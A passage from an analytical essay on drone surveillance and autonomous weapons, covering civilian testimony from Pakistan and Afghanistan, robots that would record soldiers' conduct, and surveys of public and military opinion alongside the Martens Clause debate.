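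Reprieve replied in Good Authority's *Why advocacy driven reports on drones in Pakistan can be trusted* that it had never hidden being an advocacy organisation. That is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't address selective sampling. Nextgov's *What to make of U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan* (2012) also criticises how the researchers found their witnesses, but advises against discarding the report. The interviews are good evidence of what drones did to some people, though they cannot show what share of the district stopped going to funerals.

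Fair also objects that the report blames drones for distress that had several causes. Militants were murdering people and bombing markets, and the Pakistani air force flew more than 5,500 strike sorties in the first two years of its campaign against them, while the United States carried out 379 drone strikes in ten years. The objection is strong for sleeplessness and a general fear of crowds, but weaker for some of the smaller changes in behavior. A suicide bomber is unlikely to target three friends sitting outside a house, but a man who fears an observer overhead might well go indoors.

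Her claim that armed drones usually fly too high for people to hear is less convincing. David Rohde, an American journalist whom the Taliban held captive in the region for months, described the buzz of a distant propeller as a constant reminder of death. Afghans call drones "bnngina" or "bizbizak" after the noise. Too many unconnected people report the sound for campaigners to have invented it.

Shah's own interviews produced very different results. In 2015 he questioned 147 people from North Waziristan, after an army offensive had driven hundreds of thousands of residents from their homes. Of those he questioned, 79% endorsed the drone strikes and 64% thought they hit militants accurately. Yet almost a quarter said that drones harmed people psychologically, and a journalist told him of a perception that they were "always watching us". If Shah asked everyone both questions, at least a few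 people must have endorsed the strikes while also saying that drones did psychological harm, because the two shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

That combination is reasonable. A man may be glad that a drone killed the Taliban commander who terrorised his village and still dread the sound of drones every evening. Shah's sample was not representative either, because it included many elders, lawyers, journalists and party officials. Tahir and Ahmad also reject the assumptions behind his argument. But his results show that the harm of being watched and the morality of the strikes are separate matters. People can consent to surveillance and still suffer from it, as they may accept a curfew that keeps them from visiting their parents.

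### Afghan farmers at night

*The Drone Interface* (Edney-Browne, 2020) describes interviews with 29 Afghans in Kabul and Greece in 2017. In one village in Wardak province, families share an irrigation pipe and draw lots for turns through the day and night. A farmer called Mohammed (a pseudonym) said that if he hears a drone during a night turn, he switches off his torch and goes home. The water runs to waste, and his wheat dries out before his next turn. Another farmer fears an attack when he irrigates at night because he thinks the Americans assume that only fighters use torches.

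Abdul Qodus, whose brother died in a drone attack, no longer stays overnight with friends who have lost someone, although custom expects it. Families still hold weddings and funerals but hurry through them. One man who had not slept for several nights drove to relatives in Kabul to rest. Ahmad, a 21-year-old teacher, called his life a prison, "but the prison is big". He used to spend summer evenings joking with friends.

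Edney-Browne's explanation, which resembles Foucault's, is that people ask themselves before acting what an American watching from above would think, and after a while the imagined American's opinion replaces their own. This fits Mohammed's behaviour, but he may simply have judged, correctly, that a torch could draw a missile, without changing his view of himself.

She acknowledges that her sample has limits. Only two of the 29 people were women, and she spent only two weeks in Afghanistan for safety reasons. She sought out people whom drones had injured or bereaved, and she wants the American drone programme dismantled. She also knew the earlier report on Pakistan, which may have affected what she noticed, although she let people talk freely instead of using a questionnaire. Still, people in another country, found by a different researcher, described the same kinds of change. A report of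 a wasted turn of water is also more specific than a general statement about fear, and neighbours could confirm it.

She also interviewed five American veterans of the drone programme, one of whom compared the work to sitting in a shopping mall and watching people walk past. An Afghan called Wahab, by contrast, was ashamed that airmen might see his wife and sisters, and his family closed the curtains even though they thought it was useless. If an autonomous weapon sent back no pictures, and the family knew and believed this, it would spare them that intrusion but not the danger.

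### Gaza, and drones that do not watch

The evidence from Gaza is thinner. New Lines Magazine's *How the Sound of Drones Inflicts Psychological Trauma in Ukraine* cites Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, a Geneva organisation, which reports that Israeli quadcopters hover outside windows, in the corridors of shelters and above the tents of displaced people. Euro-Med says they circle slowly before broadcasting sounds meant to terrify. New Lines doesn't give the number of witnesses, and the effects of the quadcopters are hard to separate from those of bombing, hunger and displacement. If the account is right, the operators want people to know that a drone is there, which makes the quadcopters more like Bentham's tower than a drone that hunts in secret would be.

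The same article describes civilians in Ukraine who live under attack from Shaheds, the long-range drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates that people set before launch, without tracking anyone on the ground. Oksana Ruzhenkova, who lives in Kyiv, has slept in her hallway for almost two years because of the attacks, and lies awake listening to the engines come and go. The chance of an explosion is enough to keep people awake, so lost sleep is poor evidence that they feel watched. Switching off a torch is better evidence, because it would do nothing to stop a Shahed.

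### Robots that report soldiers

A soldier's own side may also watch him. Arkin proposes that robots working beside soldiers should record the soldiers' conduct and report crimes. Robots have no friends to protect, so this would address one of the worst results of the survey of American troops in Iraq, in which many would not agree that they would report a comrade for killing a civilian.

Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office, warn that these robots could damage trust within a squad. Soldiers who know that a robot is watching them may distrust it and become less willing to support each other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers should not give each other unlawful support, but point out that a soldier who doesn't know all the facts may also hold back when help is lawful and urgent. For example, a soldier whose comrade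 shouts for covering fire at a window might hesitate because he can't see the gunman and imagines an investigator replaying the film of him shooting at someone's house.

The damage would probably depend on what triggered a report. Suppose a crime occurs on one patrol in a thousand, and the robot's software flags 90% of the patrols with crimes and 1% of the rest. Over 10,000 patrols, it would flag nine of the ten with crimes and about 100 innocent ones. More than nine in ten of the flagged patrols would have done nothing wrong, and soldiers would soon resent the robot. A robot that only recorded, with investigators viewing the footage after a death or a complaint, would avoid most of these false accusations, but it would miss crimes that nobody survived to report.

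Fewer than half of the Australian cadets rated harm to unit cohesion as important, but they were thinking of robots in general. They might have worried more about a robot that could lead to their imprisonment.

### Whether recording changes what armed people do

The best evidence comes from studies of police officers with cameras on their uniforms. In Rialto, California, Barak Ariel and colleagues randomly chose the shifts on which officers wore cameras. Officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras, though they used it only 25 times in the whole year. A much larger trial in Washington, DC, with more than 2,000 officers, found no detectable effect on the use of force or complaints.

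Ariel's later work suggests one reason the results differed so much. Across ten trials, force fell by about a third where officers followed the rule to record every encounter, but rose where they chose when to switch the camera on. Officers may have started recording only when an encounter was already turning violent, so the cameras did not necessarily cause the rise. Still, the finding favours Arkin's robots, because a soldier could not switch one off before beating someone.

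Soldiers can find other ways to avoid being seen. In Afghanistan in 2011, the British marine Alexander Blackman had his men move a wounded Taliban fighter out of view of a British surveillance camera, then shot him. He told his men that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Like a prisoner in the Panopticon, he knew the rule and roughly what the camera could see, but he used that knowledge to hide the crime instead of deciding against it. Another marine's helmet camera filmed the killing, and police found the film a year later while investigating something else. A court convicted Blackman of murder, but in 2017 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter because of his mental state.

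The helmet camera did not save the wounded man, but without it there would probably have been no trial. A robot walking with the patrol might have done better than a distant camera, since to avoid being recorded the marines would have had to leave it behind or destroy it, and either would have raised questions. But one case and a set of field trials with police are not enough to predict how much a robot would reduce crime in a frightened platoon. The police results may not apply to soldiers, who depend on each other for their lives and can't go home at night as police officers usually do.

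### What soldiers lose when a machine watches them

The loss of trust is moral as well as practical when a soldier hesitates to fire at the window, because his comrade had a right to expect help and may die without it. Someone who thinks the loss is merely practical could argue that no soldier has a right to a comrade's help in hiding a murder. If recording destroys only that kind of loyalty, nothing of moral value is lost, and the army just has to keep its squads working well. This argument is convincing about loyalty among criminals, but not about the help soldiers owe each other in combat.

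Even if every soldier fights as well as before, a robot that records everything also takes away the only privacy soldiers have on a long tour, where they eat, grieve, quarrel and complain about their officers in the same few rooms. The great majority who never hurt a civilian lose that privacy too. Airline pilots accept a voice recorder in the cockpit partly because strict rules limit who may listen and why. An army could switch the robot off inside the base and seal the recordings until there was an allegation to investigate. Soldiers might even come to value the recordings, because an honest soldier could use them to show why a shot that killed the wrong person had seemed justified.

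These harms are real, but they are smaller than the ones the army would be trying to prevent. If recording stopped three murders in a year and one soldier died because he hesitated, the army would still have strong grounds to record, because it has a special duty to stop its own men from committing murder. It could also train soldiers not to hesitate, whereas the villagers can do nothing to make the soldiers obey the law. If recording stopped no crimes, as the Washington trial suggests is possible, even a modest loss of trust would be reason enough not to record.

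### When the watcher can also kill

The argument for arming a monitor is that a recording comes too late to save the victim. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson was ready to have his crew shoot American soldiers to protect villagers, and few people now think he was wrong. A robot that could do the same might save lives.

But Thompson could see that the villagers were unarmed and that the soldiers were murdering them. Software would have a second or two to tell a murder from a lawful shot at a man with a hidden rifle, and if it mistook the lawful shot for murder, it would kill a soldier on its own side. Soldiers would then be in the Afghan farmer's position, avoiding sudden movements near civilians without knowing which movements the machine would take for a crime. Malfunctions add to the danger. Lin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007 and killed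 nine soldiers on its own side. They ask whether informing soldiers of such risks means much when soldiers generally can't refuse the work.

Commanders can use armed watchers to stop their own soldiers from retreating, as well as to prevent crimes. In 1942 Stalin ordered the Red Army to post detachments behind unreliable divisions to shoot men who fled. Drones can do this from further away. The White House said in October 2023 that Russian commanders were threatening to execute whole units that retreated from Ukrainian shelling. In October 2025 the independent Russian outlet Verstka published the names of 101 Russian servicemen accused of killing or abusing their comrades, and said it had confirmed at least 150 deaths. Its evidence came from soldiers, relatives and official complaints. According to Verstka, some commanders ordered drone pilots to drop explosives on wounded or retreating men,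 and reported the dead as killed in combat.

This is stronger evidence than online videos of drones apparently attacking their own side, since a video rarely shows whose drone it was or whether the pilot knew whom he was hitting. But this evidence doesn't show how common the practice is. People flew these drones, and some pilots may have refused such orders or missed on purpose, which a count of the dead would not record.

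An autonomous drone would not refuse an order to attack its own side's soldiers. An officer could use the feature that confines it to a square kilometre of enemy farmland to set the search area directly behind his own trench, and tell the drone to attack anyone who walked into it. A man going back for bandages would look the same as a deserter. Even a deserter has a right to a trial, which he could still get if a camera recorded him but not if the drone killed him. Whether a device watching soldiers can also kill them therefore matters a great deal. The victim of a mistake gets no hearing, and soldiers who fear the weapon behind them may stay where the enemy will kill them.

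Even if the robot were unarmed, a commander who controls the recordings could delete the film of a murdered prisoner and keep the film of a soldier who ran. Bentham worried about who would watch the inspector, and wanted any member of the public to be able to enter the tower. An army could hardly show the public its recordings during a war, but it could send them to investigators who do not answer to the unit's commander.

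## What soldiers and civilians say is acceptable, and what their opinion proves

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often point out that most people already oppose these weapons. Polls with a simple question support this. In the poll reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Ipsos described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Of those who answered, 61% opposed using them in war and 22% supported it. Ipsos asked again in 28 countries in December 2020, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% were opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure.

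Opinion looks different when researchers describe a particular weapon, or tell people how often it hits the wrong target.

### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, which began in late January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The last column is the plain average of the nine national scores.

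| What the AI does | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggests attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
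| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The fully autonomous weapon had the lowest average score in every country. The averages were 4.15 in Germany, 4.22 in Finland, 4.42 in France, 4.65 in Italy, 4.87 in Spain and 5.06 in Taiwan. The middle of the scale is 4, so only British respondents leaned against it on average.

Opinions varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation of the American answers, a measure of their spread, was 1.97, and it would have been 2 if equal numbers of Americans had chosen each point from 1 to 7. About a third of the French respondents gave no rating for this weapon. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to leave all six questions unanswered, so the scores may slightly overstate public acceptance.

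The same respondents strongly agreed that machines should "never" make decisions about life and death without human control. Average agreement on another seven-point scale ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Americans averaged 6.05, yet they rated the autonomous weapon slightly above the middle of the earlier scale.

Some of them may have been inconsistent, but the survey's wording could also explain their answers. The weapon was a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", which could suggest a gun protecting a base from vehicles. Respondents might also have thought that the officer who switches it on controls it. Jungherr and colleagues accept that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, mentions a similar pattern in Japan, where respondents somewhat preferred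 to use such weapons for homeland defence.

The best predictor of support, even for the fully autonomous weapon, was the belief that AI is good for society, for instance for the economy. A rise of one standard deviation in that belief went with a rating 0.74 points higher, while the same rise in principled opposition to lethal autonomy went with a rating only 0.17 points lower. Many people may therefore be judging the weapon partly by what they think of AI at home and at work.

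### When the machine errs less

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested how far information about errors affects people's preference between piloted and autonomous drones. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either type of drone. Participants said which they preferred after reading different information about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

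| What participants read about the risk | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to err | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat more likely to err | about 61% |
| Piloted drone much more likely to err | about 66% |

The 7% is the published figure, and the other three are estimates based on the published odds ratios. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

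A small advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to raise support for the autonomous weapon from a tiny minority to a majority. But when the risks were equal, almost nine in ten wanted a pilot, and about a third still did when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of that third may believe that a person must decide every killing. Others may have doubted the figures, as people often do when they read in a survey that a new machine is safe.

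A separate group of 300 Americans read the version without figures and guessed the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the opposition in the first row of the table probably came from the belief that the autonomous drone was more likely to make this mistake.

The researchers also tested the worry that nobody would answer for a mistake. Telling one group that officers in the chain of command would be held to account for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. They may care about accountability but give it less weight than the number of civilian deaths.

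Participants' views on dignity had a weak effect on which drone they chose. A month after the main experiment, they answered questions about whether terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that executes prisoners would violate their dignity. Those who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is hardly surprising, because believing that only humans should kill humans is nearly the same as objecting to the autonomous drone. The link was weaker when the autonomous drone was the more accurate one.

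*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that if autonomous weapons prove better at telling targets apart, "the public will support them". The experiment does not show that much. Participants had to pick one of two drones and could not call off the strike, so someone who thought both were wrong still counted as preferring one. They also read about an imaginary attack on a notorious terrorist group.

The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann examined that last problem in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. They varied the information about errors and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the kind of enemy made no significant difference, and information about errors had similar effects in all four countries.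 Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. American attitudes and hatred of terrorists therefore can't fully explain the American result, though every participant was still judging an imaginary war.

### Officers and civilians

The few surveys in which soldiers and civilians answered the same question give conflicting results on whether soldiers accept these weapons more readily than civilians do. One might expect them to, since the weapons could take soldiers' place in danger.

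Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin published one of the first surveys on this question in 2008. They asked about lethal force used by a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and a robot acting by itself. Respondents found it less acceptable the less control a person had. Those with military experience were more accepting than the general public of both human soldiers and robots, so the two groups may have differed mainly in their view of war.

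Five years later the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found something closer to the opposite. In her survey, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, and openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. The most common reason opponents gave was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. Soldiers may have been more opposed because they know better than most people how confusing such situations are.

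Ilse Verdiesen surveyed military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. On the whole, they trusted piloted drones more than autonomous weapons and thought the drones showed more respect for human dignity. But civilians who work for a defence ministry don't represent the public well.

The most recent evidence from officers comes from Finland, where Turunen and Keinonen questioned 134 officers taking the general staff course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The officers were asked to respond to the statement that advanced AI could independently manage limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many replied that a human must decide on lethal force and bear responsibility for it. Some would let AI command machines but not people. By autumn 2025, most thought the armed forces should use AI as widely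 as possible, because limits would only give the enemy the advantage.

Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' condition as a human on the loop. But many of the officers wrote that a person should have the last word, which sounds more like a human in the loop. A weapon with a human on the loop can use lethal force without a person approving it, and the dispute is about whether that is acceptable.

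Finnish officers and civilians answered different questions, so we can't tell from their answers whether the officers are more permissive. Civilians in the nine-country survey rated a weapon that destroys enemy units, while the officers considered an AI that runs an operation. The officers also had to assume that the law allowed it and that other NATO members had approved something similar. The Australian cadets answered a third question, whether they would deploy beside such a robot.

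The two Finnish groups seem close on the broad principle that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with which the civilians' average agreement was 6.12 out of 7. Worry about rivals also affects civilians. In a 2018 American poll that *Adopting AI* (2023) cites, support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing it. People can support the weapons as necessary for this reason and still think them morally worse than the ones they replace.

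### The dictates of public conscience

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague to write down the laws of war could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a clause to cover what the treaty left out. Under its modern version, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants are still protected where no treaty applies by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

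Some supporters of a ban use the Martens Clause to argue that autonomous weapons are already unlawful:

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
2. Where treaties are silent, the clause forbids weapons that offend the public conscience.
3. Polls in many countries show that most people oppose autonomous weapons.
4. Therefore these weapons offend the public conscience, and using them is unlawful.

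Lawyers disagree most about the second step. On a modest reading, the clause means only that customary law still binds states when they have no treaty. On a somewhat stronger reading, judges can use public conscience to interpret unclear rules. The argument works only on the strongest reading, that public conscience can outlaw a weapon by itself.

The International Court of Justice could have adopted that reading in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Campaigners had sent it millions of signed declarations of public conscience. The court said that the clause had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. Since those declarations did not settle whether nuclear weapons were legal, a 61% majority in an online poll is unlikely to settle whether a drone is.

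The polls are also not enough to establish the third and fourth steps, because people can oppose a weapon without finding it unconscionable. Someone may oppose autonomous drones because they will break down or cost too much. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, about 66% of opponents said that such weapons would "cross a moral line". Opponents made up 62% of the sample, so those who gave this reason were a large minority, about 41% of everyone asked (0.66 × 0.62).

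Opinion also varies between countries. In the 26-country poll, 50% of Indians supported using these weapons and 37% opposed it, while Israelis split evenly, at 41% each. If public conscience means the conscience of humanity, nobody has explained how large a majority it takes, or whether opinion in a more populous country should count for more.

The clause may matter more to diplomats than to judges. *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes that concern about public conscience has driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons. A government can cite its citizens' moral objections as a reason for a treaty without claiming that the objections are already law.

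### Which question measures conscience

Michael Horowitz ran an earlier American experiment in 2015. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, support for autonomous weapons was 41% when he described them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when he described them as more effective and protecting American soldiers. He and Carpenter then argued over which result reflects the public conscience.

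Carpenter argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that researchers should ask their questions in the plainest terms and let people explain their answers. She also objected that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons, and wrote that he would have been the first to protest if someone had described robots slaughtering civilians before asking. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had deliberately tested how firm the opposition was. He wrote that if support had not risen even for weapons that worked better or protected American troops, that would have been especially strong evidence of how much the public opposed them.

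Carpenter is right that Horowitz's scenarios were one-sided. The later experiment on drones in Nigeria has the same fault, since the autonomous drone was never the less accurate one. But people also make assumptions when they answer a plain question. Those who read nothing about errors still guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its targets more than half the time. Their opposition rested partly on a factual belief that may be false for some weapons and true for others.

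In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Jason Millar and AJung Moon accept that the Martens Clause gives the public a say, but argue that many polls are badly designed for finding out what the public thinks. A better survey would ask the same people about the same weapon before and after they read good evidence for and against it. Objections that people still held after reading it would be better evidence of conscience than a first reaction to the words "killer robot".

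### Whether revulsion is evidence

There is also a moral argument that does not depend on the law. If people all over the world recoil from the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill, they may be seeing that it is wrong even if they can't explain why. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, that repugnance can express wisdom that reason can't fully articulate. Most people's horror of torture, for example, seems more reliable than a clever argument in its favour.

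But people have felt the same revulsion at things that harmed nobody. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. The 1958 majority against such marriages was much larger than any majority against autonomous weapons, but it was wrong. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an especially poor basis for law, because societies have often directed it at unpopular groups.

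Nussbaum's objection does not discredit every moral reaction to these weapons. Disgust has usually harmed the people it was directed at, but here it is felt partly on behalf of the people the weapons would kill. Much of the opposition in surveys also seems to come less from disgust than from distrust of the software or a considered view that killing requires judgement, which are reasons people can examine.

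If about half of those asked switch to the autonomous drone when it is slightly more accurate, their first reaction was closer to a guess about who would die than a perception that killing by machine is wrong in itself. The reaction of the third who still object is better evidence for a moral objection, but they are a minority, so the argument from shared revulsion no longer has the broad agreement it depends on.

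They also still have to explain what a human being adds to the killing. *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. Heller finds this idea in nearly every critique of them. One version holds that whoever decides to kill must be able to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. A person who recoils from the drone may have a similar requirement in mind, but their reaction does not show that the requirement is sound.

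Opinion counts for more in Sparrow's argument that killing by machine is disrespectful, because he bases the meaning of respect partly on convention. But the American evidence only partly supports him. Of the 1,037 people who compared an autonomous drone with a piloted one, 41% thought that being killed by the computer program was less ethical, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. It is therefore hard to claim that convention has already made killing by machine disrespectful.

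Public opposition should still matter to governments. Citizens pay for the weapons and bear political responsibility for the wars, so a democracy has reason to listen to their objections even when those objections prove nothing about morality. Likewise, majority support for accurate drones would not make them morally permissible.

The people with most at stake are largely missing from these surveys. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask anyone in Ukraine or Russia, and participants in the drone experiments chose what to send to someone else's village. In a 2015 poll that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes, 71% wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, while 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones. Those respondents were only imagining an attack. A majority in Madrid or Taipei may decide what its own army buys, but it cannot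 accept the risk on behalf of people who live where the weapons are used, such as a farmer who has to irrigate his field at night.
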